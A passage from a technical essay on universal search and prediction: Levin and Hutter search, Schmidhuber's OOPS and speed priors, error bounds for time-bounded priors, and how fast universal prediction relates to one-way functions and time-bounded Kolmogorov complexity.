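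Majdoddin attributes these sizes mainly to how slowly the exponent falls. With C = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the fraction in the formula above is still 0.66 at n = 2^100 and falls to 0.13 only at n = 2^10,000. At such sizes even Levin's constant is comparatively small, because a program of a million bits multiplies the running time by 2^1,000,000, while a formula with 2^131071 variables has 2^(2^131071) combinations to try. On ordinary formulas, the constant alone would make the search useless.

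Levin search will also match any better algorithm that exists, though a large further gain may be impossible. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) regard as still plausible the weaker hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. If it is true, Levin search can't run that fast even on satisfiable formulas, because we could then solve 3-SAT for all formulas by stopping the search at the right deadline and declaring any unsolved formula unsatisfiable.

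### Trading the factor for a proof

Some problems have no cheap check at all. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two matrices, where he knew of no faster way to verify the answer than to do the multiplication again. His own algorithm replaces the check with a proof. It starts from a specification of the function to compute, such as a slow program known to be correct, and divides the machine's time among three processes:

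1. The first, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program p computes the specified function within a time bound t_p, it adds p and t_p to a list.
2. The second, also with 10%, calculates the time bounds on the list for the input at hand. It shares out its steps as Levin search does, so shorter programs and bounds get more.
3. The third, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one of these runs finishes.

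*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sums up the idea as a search through proofs instead of programs. The answer needs no check, because the third process runs only programs that are known to be correct. For any program p that has such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Because its runs double in length, it takes at most four times t_p(x) steps once the bound is available, and it gets 80% of the machine's time, so the total is four divided by 0.8. The constant d_p is about 40 times 2 raised to the combined length of the program and its bound. It multiplies only the time needed to calculate the bound, which is often very short. For matrix multiplication, that time grows like the square of log n.

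The drawback is the size of c_p, which is larger than 2 raised to the length of the proof in bits. A one-kilobyte proof has about 8,000 bits, so c_p would exceed 10^2,400 steps. c_p doesn't grow with the input, and it becomes negligible on large enough inputs. Schmidhuber generally prefers an additive constant to a multiplicative one, but he regards both algorithms as "academic exercises" because either constant can be too large for this universe.

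Hutter's algorithm also covers formulas without a solution. The proof assistant Lean has checked proofs of both refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It follows, as before, that Hutter's 2002 algorithm already decided 3-SAT in subexponential time on all formulas, provided that its formal system is strong enough to contain such a proof.

The restriction to provable programs also avoids an obstacle that the computer scientist Manuel Blum discovered. Some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm is compared only with programs whose correctness and speed can be proved. It is also short, since it consists of the specification plus a fixed amount of code. This explains the title of his paper, because a longer program that provably computes the same function can't have a running time that grows more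 slowly with the input.

### How large a step a learner can take

Solomonoff was less interested in moving the constant than in making it smaller. He used Levin search to find models of data, and called the cost of finding one its conceptual jump size:

conceptual jump size = t(p) / P(p)

Here t(p) is the running time of the right program and P(p) its prior probability. If P(p) is 2^-length(p), the 20-bit program above has a conceptual jump size of 1,000 × 2^20, or about a billion. Özkural puts the search time at no more than twice the conceptual jump size, which is right if the program uses exactly its last allowance of steps. If the program needs slightly more steps than the previous allowance, the search time can approach four times the conceptual jump size. Özkural also defines versions of conceptual jump size that count energy instead of time.

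The prior P can change as the learner gains experience. If the language already contains a useful concept, a program can refer to it in a few bits, and the search time then grows exponentially only with the number of new bits. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of five 20-bit parts, and each part, together with those before it, solves a simpler problem in about 1,000 steps. Searching for the whole program at once may take 2^111 steps. If the machine instead solves the five problems in order, stores each solution, and needs 5 bits to refer to an earlier one, the first search takes up to 2^31 steps and the other four up to 2^36 each. The total is about 2.8 × 10^11 steps, which takes less than five minutes at a billion steps per second.

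But someone has to supply the simpler problems in the right order, and that person must have a good idea of which concepts the later problems require. Solomonoff, for example, planned to teach his system a subset of English and basic algebra before anything harder.

### Storing solutions: OOPS

Adaptive Levin search, which Schmidhuber and his colleagues published in 1997, was an early way of learning from previous searches. Whenever a program solved a problem, the method raised that program's probability and lowered those of the alternatives. Schmidhuber later criticized this method because the size of the adjustment was arbitrary, and an adjustment that suited the first problem could slow the search on the second.

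His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, leaves the original probabilities alone and stores successful programs permanently. When a new task arrives, it divides the search time into two halves:

- One half goes to programs that begin with the most recent successful program and continue it. OOPS tests these only on the new task. On the earlier tasks the old program finishes without ever reading the added code, so it still solves them.
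- The other half goes to fresh programs, which must solve all the tasks so far. They can call stored programs, or copy and edit them.

If the old solutions are useless, dividing the time slows the search by a factor of 2, and doubling the time limits slows it by another factor of 2. A program can also redirect the rest of the search by changing the probabilities of the instructions that come after it.

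Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program generates it. Without earlier training, OOPS could not get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task that also has a recursive solution, writing n 1s followed by n 2s.

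| Task | Time since the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1s and 2s, n = 1 | under a second | A program for this case only |
| 1s and 2s, up to n = 5 | about an hour | Longer and longer extensions of that program |
| 1s and 2s, up to n = 6 | 0.3 days | A new recursive program that works for every n |
| Hanoi, up to 2 disks | more than a day | A program for these cases only |
| Hanoi, up to 3 disks | about 3 days | A recursive program that works for any number of disks |
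| Hanoi, up to 30 disks | about 4 days | The same program |

The final Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the stored program for 1s and 2s, several of which are useful for building a recursion. The whole program has a probability of 9.3 × 10^-11, whereas the other seven instructions alone, without the raised probabilities, would have a probability of 4.5 × 10^-14. The earlier solution therefore saved about 11 bits and cut the search from several years to a few days, a speed-up that Schmidhuber puts at a factor of roughly 1,000.

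The choice of instructions mattered even more. OOPS started with 73, including instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of two pegs, and Schmidhuber had raised the probabilities of the ones he expected to be useful. He calculates that a language with only the seven instructions the solution needs would give the solution a probability of 1.2 × 10^-6. That would save nearly 25 bits, and the search could then solve the ten-disk puzzle within an hour without any training. But picking those seven requires knowing the solution. The experiment shows that reuse works, but on a pair of tasks that a person had matched in advance. Even within the first family, the programs for n = 1 to 5 did not help find the general one.

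Reuse can't be expected to help on arbitrary sequences of tasks. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) cites an observation from earlier work on adaptive Levin search that solutions to different problems generally share no algorithmic information. When they share none, a stored program doesn't shorten the next one. Schmidhuber also expects stored programs to become harder to find and use as their number grows. If a million stored programs are equally likely to be useful, specifying one takes about 20 bits, which is the length of the entire program in the first example.

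## How well do time-bounded universal priors predict, and how long do they take to compute?

Levin search looks for one program that fits the data, whereas Solomonoff's predictions average over all such programs, however long they run. The simplest way to make this average computable is to ignore every program that hasn't printed the data within a fixed number of steps, t. Solomonoff suggested a time limit of this kind in 1964.

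### A fixed time limit

With the limit, the universal prior becomes

M_t(x) = sum of 2^-length(p) over all minimal programs p that print x within t steps

A machine can compute a universal prior with a time limit of t steps exactly, because a program can read at most t of its own bits in that time, which leaves only finitely many programs to run. In the toy example with the data 0101010101, any reasonable time limit removes the 10-bit program that computes for 10^30 steps, and the probability that the next bit is 0 stays at 98.1%.

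The convergence proof also works for the time-bounded prior M_t. If a program of length l can sample the first n bits from the source μ within t steps, then M_t(x) is at least 2^-l μ(x) for every string x of up to n bits. The total squared error over the n bits is then at most (l ln 2)/2.

The drawback is that someone has to choose t before seeing the data. The sum excludes every program that needs more than t steps and gives no extra weight to faster programs among the rest. It also takes a great deal of computation, because even a limit of 100 steps can admit about 2^100 programs. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) therefore fixes the length of the programs as well.

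Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, studied how to estimate the probability of the next bit when the source is "sufficiently simple". As Filan and colleagues describe his result, a source is simple if some program calculates the probability of every n-bit string in at most γ(n) steps, after reading at most α(n) of its own bits. If α grows like log n and γ is a polynomial such as n³, a single predictor learns all the simple sources and runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of n).

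The limit on program bits, α(n), makes this possible. If α(n) is 2 log2 n, there are only about n² program beginnings to try. With γ(n) = n³, running them all takes about n^5 steps. For n = 1,000 that is 10^15 steps, which take under two weeks at a billion steps per second. But 2 log2 n reaches 1,000 bits only at n = 2^500, so the predictor could not read all of a 1,000-bit program before then. Adding 1,000 bits to α would remove this delay but multiply the number of program beginnings by 2^1000.

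Vovk's predictor also can't learn every polynomial-time source. For any polynomial γ, some of these sources need a larger polynomial, and the predictor can fail on them.

### Two speed priors

A speed prior avoids the fixed limit by giving a program less weight the longer it runs. Schmidhuber proposed the original one, S_Fast, which he published under the name "speed prior" in 2002. His *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* starts from the postulate that all the strings that can't be computed within time t should together have a probability inversely proportional to t. It then gives a random procedure, GUESS, that produces strings with suitable probabilities:

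1. Toss a coin until it comes up heads. If this takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another program bit, toss the coin to supply the bit and halve the budget.
3. Stop when the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. For a program p to run for t steps, the initial budget must be about 2^length(p) · t, because reading the program halves the budget length(p) times. A budget that large has a probability of about 2^-length(p) / t. The coin tosses must also spell out p, which has a probability of 2^-length(p). Apart from a constant factor, S_Fast is therefore

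S_Fast(x) = sum of 2^(-2 · length(p)) / t(p, x)

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. The program's length counts twice, once for the tosses and once for the budget.

Filan, Hutter and Leike defined a variant in which it counts only once:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^-length(p) / t(p, x)

Each term is 2^(−q), where q is the quantity that Levin's Kt minimizes. As in Kt, an extra bit of length counts as much as doubling the running time, whereas in S_Fast it counts as much as quadrupling it.

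In the toy example, suppose the four ordinary programs take two steps per printed bit, and normalize each prior so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 100%. M with the slow 10-bit program included then assigns about 20% to a 0, while S_Kt assigns 98.9% and S_Fast assigns 99.99%. Both speed priors divide the slow program's weight by 10^30, which leaves it with almost none.

Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt also satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, and that under it programs slower than the fastest ones lose their influence as the data grow, which Schmidhuber had proved for S_Fast. Suppose one program prints n bits in n steps, and another is 20 bits shorter but needs n² steps. Under S_Kt the shorter program has 2^20/n times the weight of the faster one, so the two weights are about equal after a million bits, and after a billion the shorter program has about a thousandth of the faster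 one's weight. S_Fast gives short, slow programs more relative weight than S_Kt does. Its ratio in this example is 2^40/n, so the weights become equal only after about 10^12 bits.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) concludes that if data come from the speed prior, someone who has been searching for ever better ways to compress them should expect almost no further progress. This follows because the speed prior gives slow computations little total weight.

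### Errors on deterministic sequences

For a sequence that a program prints without any randomness, a few lines prove that both priors learn. The argument appears in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for predictors in general. Let the predictor always guess the bit that its prior considers more likely. Whenever the guess is wrong, the prior gave the true bit at most half of the available probability. After E errors, the prior's probability for the data is therefore at most 2^-E. But S_Kt gives the data at least 2^-length(p) / t(n), where p is a program for the sequence and t(n) is the time it takes to print n bits. Hence

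E ≤ length(p) + log2 t(n)

For S_Fast the same steps give 2 · length(p) + log2 t(n). If the program runs in polynomial time, log2 t(n) grows only like log n, and so does the number of errors.

If a 12-bit program prints 01 forever at two steps per bit, S_Kt makes at most 32 errors when predicting the first million bits of its output, and S_Fast makes at most 44. M makes at most 12 errors on the entire infinite sequence.

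The logarithm comes from the program's growing running time. Printing ten bits takes the 12-bit program 20 steps, and printing eleven takes 22, so its weight in S_Kt shrinks by a factor of 20/22 when the eleventh bit arrives. Without normalization, S_Kt assigns 89% probability to the next bit being 0 and 1% to its being 1, leaving 10% unassigned. After n bits, the loss per bit is about 1/n, so the total loss grows like the logarithm of n. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a similar consequence for the universe as a whole. If S_Fast generated our universe, the chance that its history continues beyond what the current phase of the search can compute is at most 50%.

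### Errors on random sources

Random sources separate the two priors. The main theorem of Filan and colleagues covers sources that are estimable in polynomial time, which means that some polynomial-time program calculates the probability of every string up to a constant factor. The predictor makes a guess at each step and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a correct guess and 1 for an error. It chooses the guess with the lowest expected loss according to S_Kt. Let L be the expected total loss over n bits of a predictor who knows the source. The S_Kt predictor's expected loss exceeds L by at most

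2D + 2√(LD)

where D grows no faster than log n.

The proof builds a decoder that turns coin tosses into samples from the source. Suppose each bit is a 0 with probability 3/4. The decoder treats the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and prints a 0 if the number is below 3/4 and a 1 otherwise. If the first toss is 0, the number is below 1/2, so the decoder can print a 0 straight away. If the first two tosses are both 1, the number is at least 3/4, so it prints a 1. For each later bit, it divides the last chosen interval in the same proportions.

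Every string x ends up with an interval of width μ(x). Inside it there is always a block at least a quarter as wide that consists of all the numbers with some fixed beginning. The tosses in that beginning, at most log2(1/μ(x)) + 2 of them, make the decoder print x. The decoder calculates about 2n probabilities along the way, each in polynomial time. So x has a program that is about as short as its probability allows and also fast, which gives

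S_Kt(x) ≥ μ(x) / (a polynomial in n)

apart from a constant factor, for typical x. For M, the same inequality holds with a constant in place of the polynomial. D is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)), so it grows like the logarithm of the polynomial, which is a multiple of log n. A general bound on loss, which Hutter had proved earlier, does the rest.

Suppose the polynomial together with the constant is 2^100 · n³, and the source is a biased coin that gives a 0 with probability 0.9. Over a million bits, someone who knows the bias guesses 0 every time and makes about 100,000 errors. D is about 111, so by the theorem S_Kt makes at most roughly 6,900 extra errors, or 0.7% of the bits. For M, which has only the factor 2^100, the same formula gives a bound of about 5,400. The penalty for running time therefore raises the bound by only about 1,500 errors in a million bits.

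Both figures are far too high for this coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the source's probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the square root drops out and the expected number of extra errors is at most D/ε. Here ε is 0.4, so S_Kt is expected to make at most about 280 extra errors in a million bits. The square root is needed only for sources whose bits are close to toss-ups, because it takes a lot of data to tell which bit is more likely.

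S_Kt's probabilities converge in a weaker sense than M's. M's total squared error stays finite, while the thesis proves that S_Kt's average error over time goes to zero with probability 1. A predictor with only this guarantee may keep making large errors forever, as long as they become rare enough. One example in the thesis is a predictor for an endless string of 1s that reverts to a probability of 1/2 at positions further and further apart.

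### Why S_Fast has no such bound

The same proof fails for S_Fast because the exponent has an extra factor of 2, which doubles the program length. If the source is deterministic, the program length is fixed, so doubling it only adds a constant. But when the source is random, the program for x has to contain the random outcomes, so its length grows with the data, and so does the amount added by doubling it.

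A typical result of 100 fair coin tosses has no program much shorter than 100 bits. Its true probability is 2^-100. S_Kt assigns it about 2^-100 divided by a polynomial, but S_Fast assigns it at most about 2^-200. The logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and S_Fast's grows in proportion to the number of tosses n, so the bound 2D + 2√(LD) allows an error on every bit.

This shows only that the proof breaks down, and S_Fast might still predict well. The coin that gives a 0 with probability 0.9 suggests what might go wrong. Doubling the program length roughly squares the probability of a string. If S_Fast's predictions followed the squares exactly, it would compare 0.81 with 0.01 and give a 0 a probability of 98.8%. Someone who only had to name the more likely bit would still guess 0, and would lose nothing by using the squared probabilities. But if wrongly guessing 0 led to twenty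 times the loss of wrongly guessing 1, the best guess would always be 1 under the true probabilities and 0 under the squared ones, so the extra loss would grow in proportion to n. The squares are only a rough guide to individual predictions, because S_Fast may differ from them by a factor that depends on the last few bits. Still, Filan and colleagues also suspect that their theorem is false for S_Fast.

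Before 2016, the only guarantee for S_Fast was the one in *The New AI*, that predictions based on it do almost as well as possible if the data come from a prior S' that S_Fast dominates. That condition is reasonable for someone who believes, as Schmidhuber was inclined to, that a fast computation generates the whole world. Coin tosses are then deterministic, and the logarithmic bound applies. But the program would have to describe the world in enough detail to reproduce every toss. Its length might exceed the number of tosses anyone will ever see, which would make the bound too large to be informative about them.

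### What the predictions cost

Both priors are computable, and the obvious method is to run the phases of Levin search and add up the weights of the programs that print x. The machine can stop when the uncounted programs can no longer change the total by more than, say, 10%.

After k phases of computing S_Fast(x), the missing contributions total at most 2^-k. Every n-bit string x has a program that copies it out, so S_Fast(x) is at least about 4^-n. Somewhat more than 2n phases are therefore enough to make the missing contributions small relative to S_Fast(x), and the number of steps is exponential in n.

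Long programs make S_Kt slow to approximate. There may be about 2^k programs of k bits that print x, each weighted by 2^-k divided by its running time. That time is at least k, because reading each bit takes a step. The contributions still missing after k phases can therefore add up to about 1/k. To get this below a tenth of S_Kt(x), which may be as small as 2^-n, the machine needs more than 2^n phases, and the number of steps doubles with every phase.

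For ten bits of data and an accuracy of 10%, ignoring the polynomial factors, computing S_Fast takes 24 phases and fewer than a billion steps. Computing S_Kt takes about 20,000 phases and more than 10^6,000 steps. So the factor that makes the proof fail for random sources also makes S_Fast much faster to compute.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors, deterministic source | Grow at most like log n | Grow at most like log n |
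| Extra loss, random source | No useful bound known | At most 2D + 2√(LD) |
| Time for an arbitrary n-bit string | Exponential: 2^O(n) | Doubly exponential: 2^(2^O(n)) |
| Time along a sequence computable in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential: 2^(n^O(1)) |
| Polynomial time on every string | Impossible | Impossible |

The first two rows cover the sources that a program can compute or estimate in polynomial time. O(n) means at most a constant times n.

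Easy sequences take less time to predict because a short, fast program gives the data a large weight, so the search can stop early. If a program of length l prints n bits in f(n) steps, S_Fast gives them a weight of at least 4^-l / f(n), and the search takes about 4^l · f(n) · log n steps. An accurate forecast also requires computing the weight of the wrong continuation. One program for that continuation follows the pattern for n bits and then breaks it, so it has to contain the number n. In the encoding that Filan and colleagues use, this takes 2 log2 n bits, which lowers the program's weight under S_Fast by a factor of n^4. For a pattern that takes n steps to print, the forecast then takes roughly n^5 steps. Someone who only wants to know which bit is more likely can stop much sooner, once the weight found for one bit exceeds the weight found for the other plus all the weight not yet found.

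"Polynomial" here conceals a constant factor like the one in Levin search, only larger. For a 100-bit program, 4^l is about 10^60.

### A predictor can't belong to the class it learns

The last row of the table follows from adding a time limit to the diagonal argument that proved M incomputable. Suppose a polynomial-time program could calculate S_Kt(x) to within 10% for every x. We could then use it to compute a sequence in polynomial time by always adding the bit that is less likely according to its estimates, because n bits take n rounds of polynomial time.

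An approximation within 10% can rank the two bits wrongly only if their probabilities are nearly equal. At each step, therefore, the true S_Kt gives the chosen bit at most 55% of the available probability, so it gives the first n bits at most 0.55^n. But some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, so S_Kt must also give those bits at least a constant divided by a polynomial in n. These bounds eventually contradict each other, so no such approximation exists. If the program has 1,000 bits and takes n³ steps, the contradiction appears by about bit 1,200. The argument also works for any error below 100%, and for S_Fast, where the contradiction appears about twice as late.

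Filan and colleagues note that M and the speed priors each learn every sequence in some class, so none of them can belong to the class it learns.

The same holds for a much larger class. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) considers programs in which each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. These programs always halt, though they may take extremely long. Leshem builds a computable predictor that, on any sequence, does about as well per bit in the long run as any predictor in this class, and proves that no predictor in the class can do the same.

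The diagonal argument rules out polynomial time but doesn't require exponential time. A predictor can learn every sequence computable in polynomial time if, at bit n, it takes the first n programs on a numbered list, runs each for n^(log2 n) steps, and follows the first one that agrees with all the data so far. From some point on, the right program is among the first n and always finishes in time. After that, each program before it can cause at most one more error, because an error eliminates it for good. The running time is about n^(1 + log2 n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n.

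The speed priors take exponential time because they add up the weights of all programs. A learner of deterministic sequences can avoid that running time, but the saving is of little practical use. This predictor needs about a billion steps at bit 32 and 10^33 at bit 1,000. A 100-bit program is around number 2^100 on the list, so the predictor won't try it until bit 2^100. Before that it has no guarantee, whereas S_Kt makes at most 100 + log2 t(n) errors from the start.

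### The questions left in 2016

Filan and colleagues left open whether S_Fast can predict random sources. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, from the same year, reports that no results comparable to those for S_Kt were known for S_Fast on such sources. The question still seems to be open, and the bounds on loss and running time seem unchanged. Computing S_Fast for arbitrary strings takes more than polynomial time and at most exponential time, and the gap between the known bounds is wider for S_Kt.

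They also proposed a more general prior that averages over sources directly and gives less weight to sources whose probabilities take longer to calculate. The same proof gives loss bounds for this prior if the sources run in polynomial time, but they could not say how long the average itself would take to compute.

The impossibility results depend on a sequence designed to defeat the predictor, and data from an ordinary source may be easier to predict. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey when estimates of time-bounded algorithmic entropy would make a version of Solomonoff induction efficient. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) connects the question to cryptography: roughly, the probabilities in a time-bounded universal prior can be computed efficiently if and only if there are no one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy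 to compute but hard to invert.

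## Could universal prediction ever be fast?

Cryptography needs strings that a short program can generate but that nobody can predict without a secret key. A fast universal predictor would predict them without the key, so if such strings exist, fast universal prediction is impossible. Conversely, if this kind of cryptography is impossible, a fast predictor exists for most of the sources that an efficient process could produce.

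### A billion bits from a 256-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a billion bits, and its code is c bits long on U. The code and seed together form a program of 256 + c bits that outputs the whole string, so M's total log loss is at most 256 + c bits. If c is 2,000, M makes at most 2,256 errors in a billion predictions, compared with about 500 million for random guessing.

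The speed priors do almost as well. If the generator takes 10^12 steps, S_Kt's error bound is only 40 higher than M's. Giving less weight to slow programs doesn't help here, because the right program is fast but hard to find.

Prediction stays hard even for someone who knows the generator's code. They can predict by averaging over all 2^256 seeds, with a total loss of at most 256 bits. After 300 bits of output, almost certainly only one seed still fits, and it determines the rest. But trying every seed takes about 10^77 runs, or more than 10^51 years at a billion billion runs per second. Levin notes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that such a string isn't random in Kolmogorov's sense, but that testing this takes an unrealistic amount of time.

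Every feasible predictor is right close to 50% of the time on a secure generator's output. Suppose a fast predictor were right on 50.1% of a billion output bits, or 501 million. On a billion real coin tosses, its number of correct guesses would rarely differ from 500 million by more than about 50,000. Counting correct guesses would then be a fast way to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, so the generator would not be secure.

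Theorems about security use seeds whose length n can grow, because trying every seed of a fixed length only multiplies the running time by a constant. "Efficient" then means taking time polynomial in n. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives the usual definition of "hard to invert" for one-way functions. Given the function's output on a random input, any efficient algorithm's chance of finding an input that produces that output must fall faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate for such a function. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, so if one-way functions exist, some efficient sources defeat every efficient predictor. According to *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), this remains true even if the predictor sees polynomially many observations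 and may make errors of constant size.

Finding a moderately short program is just as hard. *The program is still there* considers N-bit strings that have fast programs of about √N bits, such as million-bit strings with programs of about a thousand bits. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits for these strings. Fewer than 2^(N/2 + 1) programs are that short, and there are 2^N strings of N bits, so a random string almost never has one. A search that often found one for pseudorandom strings would therefore distinguish them from random strings.

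### If one-way functions do not exist

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) stated the converse in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*. They used the term "universal extrapolation" for the task of continuing a sequence from an unknown source that some program can sample within a known time T. This means estimating M_T(x), the universal prior with a time limit of T steps.

Direct sampling won't do. If M_T(x) is 2^-1000, nobody will ever see U print x by chance. Their method looks for a suitable sequence of coin tosses inside a smaller random set:

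1. Choose random numbers a and b. For each length j, they define a set of 2^j coin sequences, one for each j-bit string r, by the formula a·r + b (in a finite field).
2. For j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, look for an r whose coin sequence makes U print x.
3. Take the smallest j that works as the estimate of −log2 M_T(x).

If M_T(x) is 2^-1000, a set of 2^990 sequences probably contains none that prints x, while a set of 2^1010 probably contains at least one. For at least two-thirds of the choices of a and b, the estimate is within 3 bits of the right value. Step 2 would normally be the slow part, but U's output is easy to compute from a, b and r, so if there are no one-way functions, a fast algorithm can work backwards from the output to r.

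A further lemma improves the accuracy from 3 bits to a factor of 1 + ε. By the theorem, one-way functions don't exist if and only if some efficient algorithm achieves this accuracy with probability 1 − O(ε) when x comes from any unknown source that a program can sample in time T. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in T, the length of x and 1/ε. The guarantee is average-case, since the algorithm may fail on strings that the source rarely produces. Dividing the estimate for x0 by the estimate for x gives the predicted probability that the next bit is 0.

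This is consistent with the proof that no polynomial-time program can compute a speed prior on every string, because here the time limit T is fixed in advance and the predictor is allowed to run longer than the source.

Impagliazzo and Levin left the proof for a final version of their paper, and the first written proof appeared only in 2023. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) uses a more recent definition. The algorithm is given a source's output and must produce coin tosses that could have led to it, with nearly the right probabilities. Running the source on those tosses then yields a continuation of the data. If the source is the universal machine itself, the method requires no knowledge of what generated the data.

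A function could be hard to invert at some seed lengths and easy at others, so prediction would be fast only at some lengths. The modern theorems therefore usually assume that no function is one-way at infinitely many lengths.

### How much data the fast predictor needs

The 2023 proof, in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima), applies universal extrapolation to a source with a hidden state. An efficient process draws an initial state of s bits, and the source then emits symbols one at a time, changing its state as it goes. The learner must match the next symbol's probabilities to within ε, at a randomly chosen point in the sequence, with probability 1 − δ.

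They prove that if one-way functions don't exist, one efficient algorithm can do this for every such source after at most O(s/(ε²δ)) symbols, and it needs no description of how the source works. The converse also holds. For a 256-bit state and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 256,000 symbols, up to a constant factor. A method published by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum in 2006 required the source's code, and its bound for the same values was 256 million symbols, also up to a constant factor.

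The proof is Solomonoff's convergence argument with a time limit, and s takes the place of the length of the source's program.

The guarantee depends on what Hirahara and Nanashima call computational depth. For a string x and a time limit t, it is

−log2 Q_t(x) − K(x)

where Q_t(x) is the probability that U prints exactly x within t steps when fed random bits. A string is deep if it has a short program but none that is both short and fast. The pseudorandom string above is shallow for any t well above the generator's running time, because its shortest known program is also fast. The learner's running time is exponential in the depth of the initial state. This rarely matters for states that an efficient process draws, since such a process produces a string of depth above k with probability at most about t/2^k.

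The same paper shows that if any one of several learning tasks can be done efficiently, they all can. One of these tasks looks much easier than universal prediction. An efficient process picks an unknown function, and the learner can query its value at any inputs before guessing its value at a random new input. The guess only has to be slightly better than chance. If efficient algorithms can always do this, efficient universal extrapolation is also possible. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can always do even this easier task.

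### Computing time-bounded complexity

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, tied the existence of one-way functions to the difficulty of a single natural problem, computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. For an n-bit string x, let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". This means that for some polynomial p, every efficient randomized algorithm fails to compute K^t(x) for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, for any constant ε > 0.

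The hardness has to be mild because a trivial algorithm that outputs the string's length is nearly always close to the right answer. Fewer than one in a million 1,000-bit strings has a program shorter than 980 bits, so answering "1,000" is rarely off by more than about 20 bits.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a length ℓ and some random bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Anyone with an inverter for this function could compute K^t(z) by using it to look for a program of length 1 that prints z, then one of length 2, and so on until it finds one. Every n-bit string has a program of at most n plus a constant number of bits, so the function produces each string with probability not much below 2^-n. An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs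 therefore also rarely fails on uniformly random strings.

In the other direction, the outputs of a pseudorandom generator have low K^t and random strings have high K^t, so an algorithm that always computed K^t could tell them apart and so break the generator. But an algorithm that is wrong on a few strings might be wrong on exactly the generator's outputs, because those outputs are normally very rare. Liu and Pass avoid this with a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs then spread over too many strings for the algorithm to be wrong on most of them.

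Impagliazzo and Levin's 1990 theorem concerns an algorithm that works on data from every efficient source, whereas Liu and Pass's result concerns one that has to work only on uniformly random strings but must give exact answers. Each kind of algorithm exists if and only if one-way functions don't.

### From most sources to every source

The 2023 predictor works for most sources that an efficient process would pick. The natural counterpart to Solomonoff's predictor, which works for every computable source, would be a fast predictor that works for every efficient source. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) obtains such a predictor from a stronger assumption, that some efficient randomized algorithm outputs, for every string x and time limit t, a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n).

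The obstacle was depth. A source may have a 1,000-bit description that no efficient process is likely to produce, and data from it can then be about 1,000 bits deep. Extrapolating from all the data at once could take about 2^1000 steps. The 2025 algorithm cuts the data into blocks and gives U the earlier blocks as extra input, so it only has to look for coin tosses that reproduce the current block so far. By a chain rule proved in the paper, the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier ones given, add up to at most the depth of the whole plus O(log t) per block. With 100 blocks, the 1,000 bits average 10 bits per block, and 2^10 is only about a thousand.

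For a 1,000-bit source of single bits and ε = δ = 0.1, one version of the algorithm needs about a million observations, apart from constants. By the convergence theorem, M needs up to about 347,000 for the same accuracy, so the time limit requires little extra data. But this version's running time is t^O(1/δ), a polynomial whose degree grows as the allowed failure rate δ falls. Another version runs in polynomial time with a degree that doesn't depend on δ, but its bound on the number of observations is about 10^14 in this example, apart from constants and logarithms.

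The 2023 and 2025 assumptions differ in how an algorithm may fail. The 2025 assumption holds exactly when an efficient algorithm can compute K^t for most random strings and reports failure when it can't. In the 2023 setting, the algorithm may give wrong answers without warning. Liu and Pass illustrate the difference with random 3-SAT formulas that have 1,000 clauses per variable. Almost none of these formulas has a solution, so the answer "no solution" is nearly always right, but nobody knows an efficient method that is never wrong and rarely fails to answer. It is not known whether the two assumptions are equivalent.

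### What P versus NP would settle

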